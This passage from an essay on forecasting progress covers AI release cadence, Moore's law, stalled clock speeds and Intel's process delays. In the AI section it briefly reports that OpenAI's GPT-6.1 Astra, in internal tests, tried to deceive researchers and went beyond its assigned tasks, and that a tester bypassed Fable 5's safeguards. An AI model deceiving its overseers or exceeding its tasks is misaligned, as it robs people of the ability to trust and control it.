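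The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports similar results, with 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5 Pro took the record from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September data but trails it by 0.3 in Epoch AI's data on how long each leader lasted, so it never set a record in the Epoch AI data.

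### Six ways to count a release

Others draw the line between a release and an update in different places. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, lists 223 releases from ten companies. The investor Tunguz counts everything the major companies release and, separately, steps of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) is stricter, leaving out point releases and following five companies.

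| What counts as a release | Typical gap in 2026 (days) | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Any model from a major company (Tunguz) | 1.5 | flat since November 2025 |
| Any public frontier language model (Keenable) | 3.9 | slightly faster than the 4.3 of 2025 |
| Flagship models from seven companies (Segreto) | 8 | much faster than the 14 of 2025 |
| Major versions from five companies (SwiftAlerts) | 21 | faster at two companies |
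| New best score on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 45 to 53 | about the same as in 2025 |
| Step of three points or more on an index (Tunguz) | about 107 | not given |

The typical gap ranges from a day and a half to three and a half months, depending on the count. By the broadest count, the industry has almost reached the daily release that Segreto forecasts for 2029, but this is clearly not the event the forecast is about. The gap falls steeply from 2025 to 2026 in Segreto's count but barely in the longer list, where 55 releases by the end of July put 2026 on course for about 94, compared with 84 in 2025. Keenable also tracks the leaders on a different benchmark index. The average of the last five gaps there fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

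A longer list of releases gives a better measure of the current pace. If releases arrive at random around a steady rate, a count of 23 has a typical error of √23, or about 5, so Segreto's figure for early 2026 is accurate to within about a fifth. But a forecast for 2029 depends on how the pace changes from year to year, and adding small models to the list doesn't add any years. Even a list of 6,700 releases over the same period would give only the three yearly changes that Segreto's four averages give, one fewer than the number of changes between GPT intervals.

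Releasing smaller updates more often can also shorten the gaps without speeding up progress. If a company replaces one large annual release with twelve monthly ones that add up to the same improvement, the gap falls from 365 days to about 30, but its models at the end of the year are no better than they would have been. The extra releases are also not independent data points. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on the same day. Segreto counts a launch like that once, but a list that counted all three models would add two zero-day gaps that came from a single decision.

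### The case that faster release means faster progress

Some people still think the pace of releases is a useful signal. In June 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, companies with such AI should ship faster and faster. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing so and others were not. SwiftAlerts tested the claim and broadly agreed. Over the period it studied, Anthropic's annual release rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled, while DeepSeek's held steady and Google's was flat until a burst in spring 2026. The proposed mechanism is that engineers use the current model to write the training and testing software for the next one, so each release makes the next a little quicker.

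SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a simple decision to ship more often would produce the same chart. Competition could also explain the shorter gaps. Segreto argues that a company that slows down soon loses customers, so none can risk slowing down. Later dates in Epoch AI's data favour explanations that apply to the whole industry. By mid-August 2026, Meta had updated Muse Spark after 92 days and then after 27, xAI had released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 within 35 days of each other, and Google had released two versions of Gemini Flash within 23 days. If Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up because of an advantage that only they had, their rivals should not have been able to match them within two months. It is still possible that engineers at all these companies now have AI models good enough to help them release faster.

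How long the acceleration can last also depends on which explanation is right. Suppose that competition pushes a company to cut its safety testing from eight months to two. The first model under the new policy arrives six months sooner than it would have, and so does every later one, so only one interval gets shorter. Later intervals return to the length that training allows. The switch to smaller updates is also a one-time change, as Segreto points out, and the next halving would need a new cause. Shorter training runs or AI-assisted research could keep shrinking the gaps for longer, though computing power or money may still set a limit.

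The most useful test is how much capability the industry adds per year on a fixed scale. Doubling the number of releases per year doubles yearly progress only if each release adds as much as before. If yearly progress stays the same, the average increment has halved. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose in a straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, while Segreto's pooled gap fell by well over half. This steady rate fits smaller increments much better than faster progress, at least up to mid-2026. AI-assisted research might still have kept progress at 14 points a year when it would otherwise have slowed.

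Knowing when each training run started and ended would help separate the remaining causes. A forecaster could then see whether training had become shorter or whether models were released sooner after training. It would also help to know whether each new version came from a new large training run or from further training of an existing model. More capability for the same computing power and staff would be better evidence of AI-assisted research than more launches.

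### Models that are ready, withdrawn or never released

Release dates also depend on decisions that have little to do with whether a model works. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was apparently more capable than its predecessor. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, but that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

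The cancellation left a longer gap in the release series. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models, on 18 November, 76 days after GPT-6 Astra. Had the October launch gone ahead, those 76 days would have contained two gaps averaging 38 days, close to Segreto's 35 for OpenAI. A forecaster looking only at launch dates would see OpenAI's release pace halve.

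Safety concerns also delayed GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 therefore include a safety delay of unknown length. At about the same time, Anthropic was insisting that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests that this disagreement could put the two companies on different release timelines. That would make a trend fitted to both companies even harder to interpret.

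Governments can also intervene. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials said that a tester had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyberweapon, while Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, but Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

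A list of first release dates shows none of this. Fable 5 counts as released on 9 June, although the public could use it for only three of the next 22 days. Past intervals could not have helped anyone forecast the withdrawal either, because it was, according to Rozenshtein, the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A forecaster might now want to allow for more such interventions, but has little evidence to base that on. By October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

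The most important problem for a capability forecast is that the best models may not be on the list. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. An unreleased research version of Claude had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who waited for a public model to reach that threshold would date it too late. Employees are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, the gaps between public releases could grow very long while internal models kept improving.

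## Moore's 1965 forecast and the end of rising clock speeds

Perhaps the most famous forecast from a handful of points is about computer chips. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He predicted that by 1975 manufacturers would get the lowest cost per component by putting 65,000 components on a single chip. In 1965, the lowest-cost number was about 50.

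### Five points and a straight line

Moore's argument starts from cost. For simple circuits, a piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But as the number grows, fewer of the finished chips work, and eventually the cost of the failed chips outweighs the savings. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, and Moore plotted how that number had changed.

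According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The first was a single transistor, not an integrated circuit. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, with the number of components doubling every year. Starting from one component in 1959, 16 doublings give 65,536 in 1975. He called the long-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

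This forecast applies the trend rule, using about six years of data to predict ten years ahead. Small changes to the rate alter the result considerably. Starting from 64 components in 1965, doubling every 13 months instead of 12 gives 38,000 in 1975. The article's own cost estimates rise from 50 components in 1965 to about 1,000 in 1970, and another 20-fold increase would give only 20,000 in 1975.

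The most complex chip on sale in 1975 had about 32,000 components. *Better, Cheaper Chips*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports nine doublings in the ten years. Moore's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, a small error given that the component count had grown more than 500-fold. The estimate of 20,000 would have been slightly closer. Moore (1995) says in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he had not expected much precision and mostly wanted to persuade people that the technology had a future.

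### Splitting the growth into causes

Moore, by then at Intel, returned to the plot ten years later and asked where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, splits it into factors that multiply together. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the 1959 transistor, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. Yearly doubling over 16 years gives about 65,000-fold, so a factor of about 100 was left over. Moore put it down to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on insulation and wiring. (The 100 comes from the fitted line. Using the 32,000 components that the chip really had, the remainder is 50.)

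Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to larger chips or finer lines, but he thought there was little left to gain from packing components more cleverly. The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device, a kind of memory whose working parts sit side by side with almost no space between them, so better packing could add another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

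The original rate gives 67 million components for 1985, which is far too high. Memory chips with that many transistors were only about to go on sale when Moore looked back in 1995. Growth at a constant rate from 32,000 in 1975 to 67 million in 1995 gives about 1.5 million in 1985, which is the benchmark in this table.

| Assumption | Components in 1985 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year since 1959 | 67 million | 45 times too high |
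| Doubling every year from the true 1975 count | 34 million | 23 times too high |
| Every year until 1980, then every two years | 5.9 million | 4 times too high |
| Every two years from 1975 | 1.0 million | 29 percent too low |
| Growth from chip area and finer lines only | 1.9 million | 25 percent too high |

The last row gives the best forecast. It starts from the 640-fold increase over 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years, and leaves out the contribution from the cause that Moore expected to run out. In 1995 Moore said he should have made this forecast.

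Moore's actual forecast was closer to the third row because he relied on what he knew about Intel's upcoming products. Intel had a charge-coupled memory with four times the capacity almost ready for launch and was working on one with 16 times the capacity, which seemed to guarantee a few more years of yearly doubling. Then engineers discovered that radiation from the packaging material was erasing bits of stored data. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to it. Intel never sold the new memories, and the slowdown began at once. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have misled a forecaster in much the same way.

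### Why the line held for ten years

The 1965 forecast may have succeeded because Moore understood the technology. He had certainly checked that its figure of 65,000 components per chip was feasible. With the dimensions already in use, a square inch of silicon had room for a quarter of a million components, so 65,000 would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. Raising the share of chips that worked needed engineering effort but no new science.

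This was good evidence that manufacturers could build such a chip, but weak evidence of when they would. In 1975 Moore expected even the largest chips of 1980 to cover only about 0.09 square inches, so manufacturers had packed components far more tightly than the 1965 calculation required. He measured the separate causes of growth only after the ten years were over, so the analysis improved only his next forecast.

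The economic motive has better support. A manufacturer that could reliably put more components on a chip could sell each component for less, and Moore expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in five years. Buyers kept finding new uses for cheaper electronics. This explains why companies kept paying for progress, but not why the number of components per chip grew by a factor of 2 each year instead of 1.5, since the motive was just as strong after 1975, when growth slowed.

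A third idea is that the forecast came true because the industry planned around it. The evidence comes mostly from later decades. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first intended the forecast to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips, and it became a guiding principle for the industry. By 1995 an industry association had published a technology road map running to 2010. In a press release, Intel (2004) described its effort to develop a new manufacturing process every two years as "in accordance with Moore's Law". Such planning plausibly helped, since makers of production equipment need to know years ahead what size of transistor their customers will want.

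There is little sign, though, that anyone used the original forecast as a target during the decade it covered. If aiming for a trend were enough to sustain it, the industry should also have kept up the yearly doubling after 1975. Planning did not sustain the later rise in clock speeds either. Pohlman (2001), in a presentation for the supplier Primarion, set out the power supply and data connections that 10 GHz processors would need, but Intel never sold a processor at that speed.

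### How smaller transistors made faster chips

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Gruener reports in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that Intel's PC processors went from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a more than 750-fold increase. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, puts the increase over the preceding decade at 50-fold, a doubling every 21 months. The number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 23.5 months since the first one. In 2001, clock speed would have looked like the stronger of the two trends, although it had flattened for a while in the 1980s.

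Both trends depended on making transistors smaller. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out why this could make chips faster without making them hotter. Their rules, now known as Dennard scaling, divide the transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor, κ.

The smaller transistor switches κ times as fast. Each switch uses energy proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge needed per volt. Both fall by a factor of κ, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of κ³. Power is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second, so it is multiplied by (1/κ³) × κ = 1/κ². The transistor's area also shrinks by a factor of κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With κ = 1.4, a typical step from one manufacturing generation to the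 next, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and runs 1.4 times as fast on the same power.

The rules work only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and if the supply voltage falls while the threshold stays the same, the transistor gets slower. Designers therefore lowered both. But some electrons always have enough heat energy to cross a transistor that is supposed to be off. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that this leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. At 300 millivolts, it is about 100,000 times as large. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the electrons' energy depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size.

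Lowering the voltage eventually stopped being worthwhile. ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) puts the limit where leakage makes up about half of a chip's power. Once the voltage is fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. Twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast then need κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ² times the power, so power doubles each generation.

Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling alone would have. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, find that clock speed doubled with each generation, when faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.4. The rest came from doing less work in each clock cycle. At the end of the 1980s, a basic circuit could switch 60 to 90 times in one cycle. By 2003–2004, it could switch only 12 to 25 times. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast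 as Intel's older 486 would have been in the same technology, but it used 23 times the power. Like Moore's cleverness, this method had a limit, because a cycle has to be long enough to do some work.

### Intel's forecasts of 10 GHz

Intel expected clock speeds to keep rising. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported that in December 2000 the company presented a new transistor it planned to use in 10 GHz processors. In June 2001 Intel (2001) announced an even smaller transistor and a higher target speed. Speaking for Intel that August, Otellini (2001) said in *Keynote Transcript* that the Pentium 4's design would reach 10 GHz over its lifetime. The fastest version, released the day before, ran at 2 GHz.

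Outsiders agreed. *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, an article on the hardware review site AnandTech, based its forecast on Intel's previous processor design, which had started at 150 MHz and was heading for about 1.3 GHz, a ninefold increase. If the Pentium 4's design sped up by a similar factor, it would reach 8 to 10 GHz. The article extrapolated from a single example, as Aschenbrenner did with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

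The forecasts were plausible given the trend. Starting from 2 GHz in August 2001, doubling every two years gives 10 GHz in spring 2006 and 20 GHz in spring 2008. But Intel's fastest chips ran at only 3.2 GHz in June 2003, 3.4 GHz in February 2004 and 3.8 GHz in late 2004. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4, though The Register (2004) said the company would probably still pass 4 GHz in 2006.

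The National Research Council estimates that growth slowed around 2004 from a factor of 100 per decade to a factor of 2 per decade. The table's last column applies the slower rate to the 3.8 GHz of 2004, so it shows a trend rather than the speeds of chips Intel sold.

| Forecast | Speed (GHz) | Due | Speed at the slower rate (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnandTech | 8 to 10 | 2005 | 4.1 |
| Intel, December 2000 | 10 | 2005 to 2010 | 4.1 to 5.8 |
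| Intel, June 2001 | nearly 20 | about 2007 | 4.7 |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 20 to 30 | 2010 | 5.8 |

In June 2001, Intel forecast that in about 2007 it would have processors with a billion transistors running at nearly 20 GHz, made using a process with 45-nanometre features. The process arrived on time, and Intel used it for chips with more than 800 million transistors, close to the forecast. But the forecast speed was about five times that of Intel's 3.8 GHz chip of 2004.

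Intel's managers attributed the change to power consumption. "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," Otellini said, according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. Air cooling can remove at most about 130 watts from a chip. Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, told Gibson (2004), in *Intels Barrett*, that people at the company called the change "the right-hand turn". From then on Intel would use its extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, each running at a moderate speed.

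### What engineers knew about heat

In 2001, there were signs in the physics of transistors, though not in the clock-speed curve, that clock speeds would stop rising. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage was the one thing that did not shrink with the rest of the transistor. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review posted on a forum, describes a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that predicted leakage would remain fairly unproblematic until 2004. The industry's 1999 road map warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems with no known solution, that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003.

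In his 2001 paper, Gelsinger extended the trends in transistors, chip size and clock speed to 2008 and found that the power required would be far too high for any practical use. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), he said that chips on their current path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. He also recommended putting several processors on a chip, the solution Intel adopted three years later. Yet he ended the paper by predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

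He had some reason to be bold. In 1989 he and his colleagues at Intel had predicted that the processors of 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, and by that year Intel was selling chips at 1 GHz and above. Heat had also looked like a barrier in the early 1980s, when the power of leading chips rose from about one watt to more than ten. The industry then cut power roughly tenfold by moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power almost only when it switches. Hot Chips' *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, the slides of an industry keynote, calls power challenges "neither new nor fundamental" and quotes Moore's 1965 question about heat.

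Engineers knew which limit was coming and roughly when, but not whether someone would find a way around it. A forecaster who predicted the end of the trend at every warning about heat would have been wrong in the 1980s. But a forecaster could still have used what engineers knew to improve on a single trend line, by predicting perhaps 20 GHz in 2010 if voltages kept falling and a few gigahertz if they did not.

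Intel's forecasts of December 2000 and June 2001 both assumed that processors would run on less than one volt, so supply voltage was a trend to watch. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it had fallen in step with the size of a chip's features since the mid-1990s, but in high-performance processors it began to lag at the 180-nanometre generation, which Gelsinger described as current in February 2001. Voltage was therefore already departing from its trend while clock speed was still rising on schedule. A lag in one generation would have been weak evidence on its own, but there was a physical reason to expect it.

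### Plots that people forget

Moore's plot is famous because its forecast was right, which makes it poor evidence that short trends are reliable in general. Suppose engineers in the 1960s drew a hundred plots of five points each, and one forecast in ten was right within a factor of two. If textbooks include only the ten successes, their readers will conclude that five points are enough for a good forecast. How much Moore's success supports other forecasts from short trends depends on how many similar plots failed, and nobody seems to have recorded that number.

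Moore himself gave a deliberately absurd example of extrapolation in his 1995 talk. He plotted the chip industry's sales as a share of world output. The share was about 0.1 percent in 1986, and the trend would take it to 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025, and 100 percent by the middle of the century. He used the plot to argue that the industry's growth had to slow soon, while the cost of its factories was still rising exponentially.

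People also remember Moore's law itself selectively. The yearly doubling he forecast in 1965 lasted until 1975, and most people know the revised version. By 1995, Moore remarked, the name covered almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on logarithmic paper. Many people took it to include ever faster processors. When clock speeds stalled, the law kept its reputation because transistor counts were still growing, and people could say it had only ever been about those. A fairer test would fix the quantity and the rate in advance and score a whole set of technologies, including the ones that disappointed.

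## Intel's two-year manufacturing generations

Intel's manufacturing schedule resembles the GPT series more closely than Moore's plot does, because it is a list of launch dates from a single company. It was also far more regular. Until 2014, almost any simple rule would have predicted the next launch to within a few months, but all of these rules missed the first launch after that by more than two years.

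### Tick and tock

A manufacturing process is the set of machines, materials and steps that a factory uses to make chips, and each new generation makes the transistors smaller. Intel named its generations after a length in nanometres (nm), each roughly 0.7 times the last. Bohr (2006), in *Intel First to Demonstrate Working 45 nm Chips*, says that moving from 65 nm to 45 nm would fit about twice as many transistors in the same area, cut the power per switch by over 30 percent, and either speed up switching or greatly reduce leakage. Bohr, who directed the company's process architecture, also states that Intel develops a new generation every two years.

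From 2007 Intel tied its products to this schedule with a plan called tick-tock. In one year (the tick) it moved an existing chip design to a new process, and in the next (the tock) it introduced a new design on that process. New processes and new designs both have early problems, as SemiAccurate explains, and the plan kept Intel from having to solve both at once. It also gave computer makers a new chip every year. But if a process was late, the designs that depended on it were delayed too.

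The table dates each generation by its first volume products.

| Process | First volume products | Months since the previous process |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | January 2006 | – |
| 45 nm | November 2007 | 22 |
| 32 nm | January 2010 | 26 |
| 22 nm | April 2012 | 27 |
| 14 nm | October 2014 | 30 |
| 10 nm | August 2019 | 58 |
| Intel 4 (originally 7 nm) | December 2023 | 52 |
| 18A | January 2026 | 25 |

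The early dates come from Intel's announcements. Intel launched the Core Duo on 5 January 2006, although it had been shipping 65 nm chips for revenue since the previous October (Intel, 2006). The 45 nm launch is in Intel's *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips* (2007), and the 32 nm launch is in Intel (2010). For 14 nm, Intel presented the Core M processor in September 2014 and promised the first computers for October (Intel, 2014).

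The later dates need more judgement. Intel sold one 10 nm laptop processor in small numbers in 2018, and counting it would shorten the 58 months to 43. The 18A process was in volume production in the second half of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026), and laptops with the chips went on general sale in January. The table leaves out the names Intel 7, Intel 3 and 20A, which Intel also used.

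### The hindcast

The two-year rule uses Intel's stated interval and always forecasts 24 months. The next table compares it with the persistence and mean rules, with errors in brackets. A minus sign means the forecast date was too early. The comparison starts at 32 nm because the other two rules need one past interval.

| Process | Actual months | Two-year rule | Persistence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
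| 32 nm | 26 | 24 (−2) | 22 (−4) | 22 (−4) |
| 22 nm | 27 | 24 (−3) | 26 (−1) | 24 (−3) |
| 14 nm | 30 | 24 (−6) | 27 (−3) | 25 (−5) |
| 10 nm | 58 | 24 (−34) | 30 (−28) | 26 (−32) |
| Intel 4 | 52 | 24 (−28) | 58 (+6) | 33 (−19) |
| 18A | 25 | 24 (−1) | 52 (+27) | 36 (+11) |
| Average error up to 14 nm | | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Average error after 14 nm | | 21.0 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Up to 14 nm, choosing the best rule over the worst would have reduced a forecaster's error by about six weeks. The regime change after 14 nm added about 17 months to the average error of every rule. The rules failed at different times. Persistence adjusted after one miss and came within six months on Intel 4, but it missed 18A by more than two years because the interval returned to its old length. The two-year rule missed twice and was then almost exactly right.

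A prediction interval would not have helped. In October 2014 the formula with logarithms, applied to the four intervals so far, gave an 80 percent range of 21 to 33 months for 10 nm and about a 0.6 percent chance of a wait of 58 months or more. The range was narrow because the past intervals were similar, but their similarity was no evidence about what would happen if engineers hit a new kind of problem. The cruder rank argument, which uses only the order of the intervals, gave a better warning because it put the chance that the next interval would be the longest yet at one in five. It did not estimate how much longer that interval would be.

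### Why 10 nm took almost five years

Chip makers print a circuit by shining light through a mask onto a silicon wafer. Intel was using light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nm in one exposure. Multiple patterning gets around this limit by building up a single layer in several passes. Intel's 14 nm process already used double patterning. *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips* (Merritt, 2012) reported that Bohr expected some layers to need quadruple patterning for the 10 nm process, which he called "still economical". CDRinfo reported that three to five of the metal layers, which hold the wiring, would need triple patterning.

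Every extra pass is another chance to ruin a chip. If each critical step leaves 99 percent of the chips intact, 61 percent (0.99⁵⁰) still work after 50 steps and only 37 percent after 100. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A process with a low yield can be technically finished but produce chips that are too expensive to sell.

Intel made the problem harder by trying to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area at 10 nm as at 14 nm, instead of the usual doubling. Finer patterns need more passes and leave less room for misalignment between them. Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print with light of a far shorter wavelength, would have removed many of the passes, but they were not ready for Intel to use at 10 nm. In April 2018 Intel postponed volume production again, to 2019, because yield was improving too slowly.

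The way engineers raise yields helps explain why the delay grew so long. In Electronics360's *Intel Delays 14-nm Broadwell, Posts Mixed Q3* (2013), Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said engineers put a group of fixes into one run of wafers and expect the yield to rise. Sometimes it doesn't, and they have to try something else. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds this will take, and more processing steps make each round longer. A product scheduled for the usual number of rounds can therefore arrive a little early or very late.

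Howse and Smith report in *Tick Tock On The Rocks* (2015) that Intel filled the gap with a third generation of 14 nm processors, Kaby Lake, partly because computer makers wanted something new to sell each year. In 2016 Intel replaced tick-tock with a three-step cycle of process, design and optimization. Its processors kept arriving about once a year, so a forecaster who counted product launches would have seen no slowdown.

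### A "small blip" at 14 nm

The 10 nm delay would probably have been hard to foresee in 2014 or 2015. The 14 nm process was late, but its interval was only three months longer than the one before. When Krzanich announced the 14 nm delay in October 2013, he blamed the number of defects and called the delay "a small blip in schedule". Jones (2014) wrote in *Intel 2014 Investor Meeting and 14nm Status* that by November 2014 the yields were "finally looking pretty good". AnandTech's *Intel at ISSCC 2015* reports that Intel had changed its testing to avoid similar delays at 10 nm, and that its 10 nm pilot lines were running 50 percent faster than the 14 nm ones had.

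The dates, however, were mild evidence that the intervals were getting longer. The four intervals were 22, 26, 27 and 30 months, and a random ordering would put them in increasing order one time in 24. The trend rule forecast a next interval of 33 months, ending in July 2017. That was closer than the other rules' forecasts, but still 25 months too early.

The engineering evidence was stronger. AnandTech's *Intel's 14nm Technology in Detail* reported in August 2014 that 14 nm yields had trailed those of 22 nm at every comparable point. Intel said the extra masks needed for 14 nm were a major reason for the delay. It had known since 2012 that 10 nm would need even more, so this problem was going to get worse whatever Intel did about testing. Executives had also become less willing to give dates. In November 2014 the finance chief, Stacy Smith, said Intel had been "giving too much insight too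 far in advance", according to a forum post, *Intel 10nm delayed by 9 months?*.

In July 2015 Krzanich agreed that the slip was part of a pattern. MacTech (2015) quotes him as saying that the move to 10 nm was the "same thing that happened" on the way to 14 nm, with lithography getting harder and the number of patterning steps growing. He told investors that the interval was now "closer to two-and-a-half years than two", according to bit-tech's *Intel confirms 10nm Cannonlake delay, tick-tock miss*.

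The 14 nm slip was therefore a warning of only a modest slowdown. It justified adding six months or a year to the forecast and, more importantly, allowing for a much longer delay if multiple patterning went badly. It was not enough to justify a 58-month forecast in 2015.

### Intel's own schedules

Intel's managers knew about yields, equipment orders and test results that outsiders could not see. The table shows how well they used this information to forecast when products would arrive. The last column gives the time from the end of the promised period to the first volume products.

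| Date of forecast | Process | Promised for | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 45 nm | second half of 2007 | 0 |
| September 2007 | 32 nm | 2009 | 1 |
| September 2012 | 14 nm | end of 2013 | 10 |
| February 2015 | 10 nm | 2016 | 32 |
| July 2015 | 10 nm | second half of 2017 | 20 |
| July 2015 | 7 nm, later Intel 4 | 2019 | 48 |
| July 2021 | Intel 4 | 2023 | 0 |
| July 2021 | 18A | early 2025 | 10 |

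Some of these promises were for the start of production, which comes some months before the first sale, so the table slightly overstates Intel's delays. No process arrived before its promised period. When Intel's dates were wrong, they were always too early, while the simple rules erred in both directions. A forecaster could therefore have corrected Intel's dates by adding a margin.

Inside knowledge added little when the technical problem was unsolved. In July 2015 Intel forecast that 10 nm would come out in late 2017. The persistence rule, applied nine months earlier when 14 nm came out, gave April 2017, at most eight months before Intel's date. The process came out in August 2019, well after both dates. Bohr had been even more optimistic about the next process, 7 nm. In February 2015 he thought it could be manufactured by 2018 without extreme ultraviolet light, according to *Intel confident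 it can shrink to 7nm in 2018 without EUV* (De Maesschalck, 2015). That process, Intel 4, came out in 2023 and uses extreme ultraviolet light extensively.

Early test chips were also an imperfect guide to release dates. Intel showed working 65 nm memory chips 21 months before the first 65 nm processors went on sale, and 45 nm ones 22 months before. Intel (2007) demonstrated 32 nm chips that September, and adding 22 months gave a predicted release date of July 2009. The processors went on sale six months after that date, while the two-year rule was off by only two months.

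Intel's 2021 schedule was much more accurate. Its new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, set out a plan that became known as "five nodes in four years". Intel (2021) listed Intel 7 for that year, Intel 4 products for 2023, Intel 3 ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2023, 20A in 2024 and 18A in early 2025. Intel 4 products arrived on schedule in December 2023, and the first Intel 3 server chips followed in June 2024. Intel dropped 20A in September 2024 and moved its engineers to 18A, which was late by months instead of years.

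Someone using the rules in July 2021 would have counted from the 10 nm launch in August 2019. For Intel 4, the two-year rule gave August 2021, the mean rule May 2022 and persistence June 2024, and Intel's plan was more accurate than all three. For 18A, two generations ahead, the rules gave August 2023, January 2025 and April 2029, in the same order, and Intel's plan was about as accurate as the mean rule and much more accurate than the other two. One plausible reason for the improvement is that other manufacturers were already using extreme ultraviolet machines in volume by 2021, so Intel was scheduling work that others had shown to be possible.

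### How 10 nm became Intel 7

The 2021 plan also changed the process names. The improved version of 10 nm that Intel had been developing, called 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin, became Intel 7, and 7 nm became Intel 4.

Intel had a reasonable case. Node names had not matched the length of a transistor's gate since 1997, and manufacturers used them differently. According to an Intel fact sheet, other companies' "10 nm" processes would have about the same density as Intel's 14 nm process. A customer comparing names alone would have thought Intel was a generation further behind than it was.

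For a forecaster, though, the new names make the series look regular again. Intel 7 products went on sale in November 2021. If Intel 7 counts as a generation, the 52 months between 10 nm and Intel 4 split into intervals of 27 and 25 months, and Intel seems to have returned to its two-year schedule right after missing it badly once.

| Which processes count | Intervals after 14 nm (months) | Average error, two-year rule | Persistence | Mean |
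|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm, Intel 4, 18A | 58, 52, 25 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
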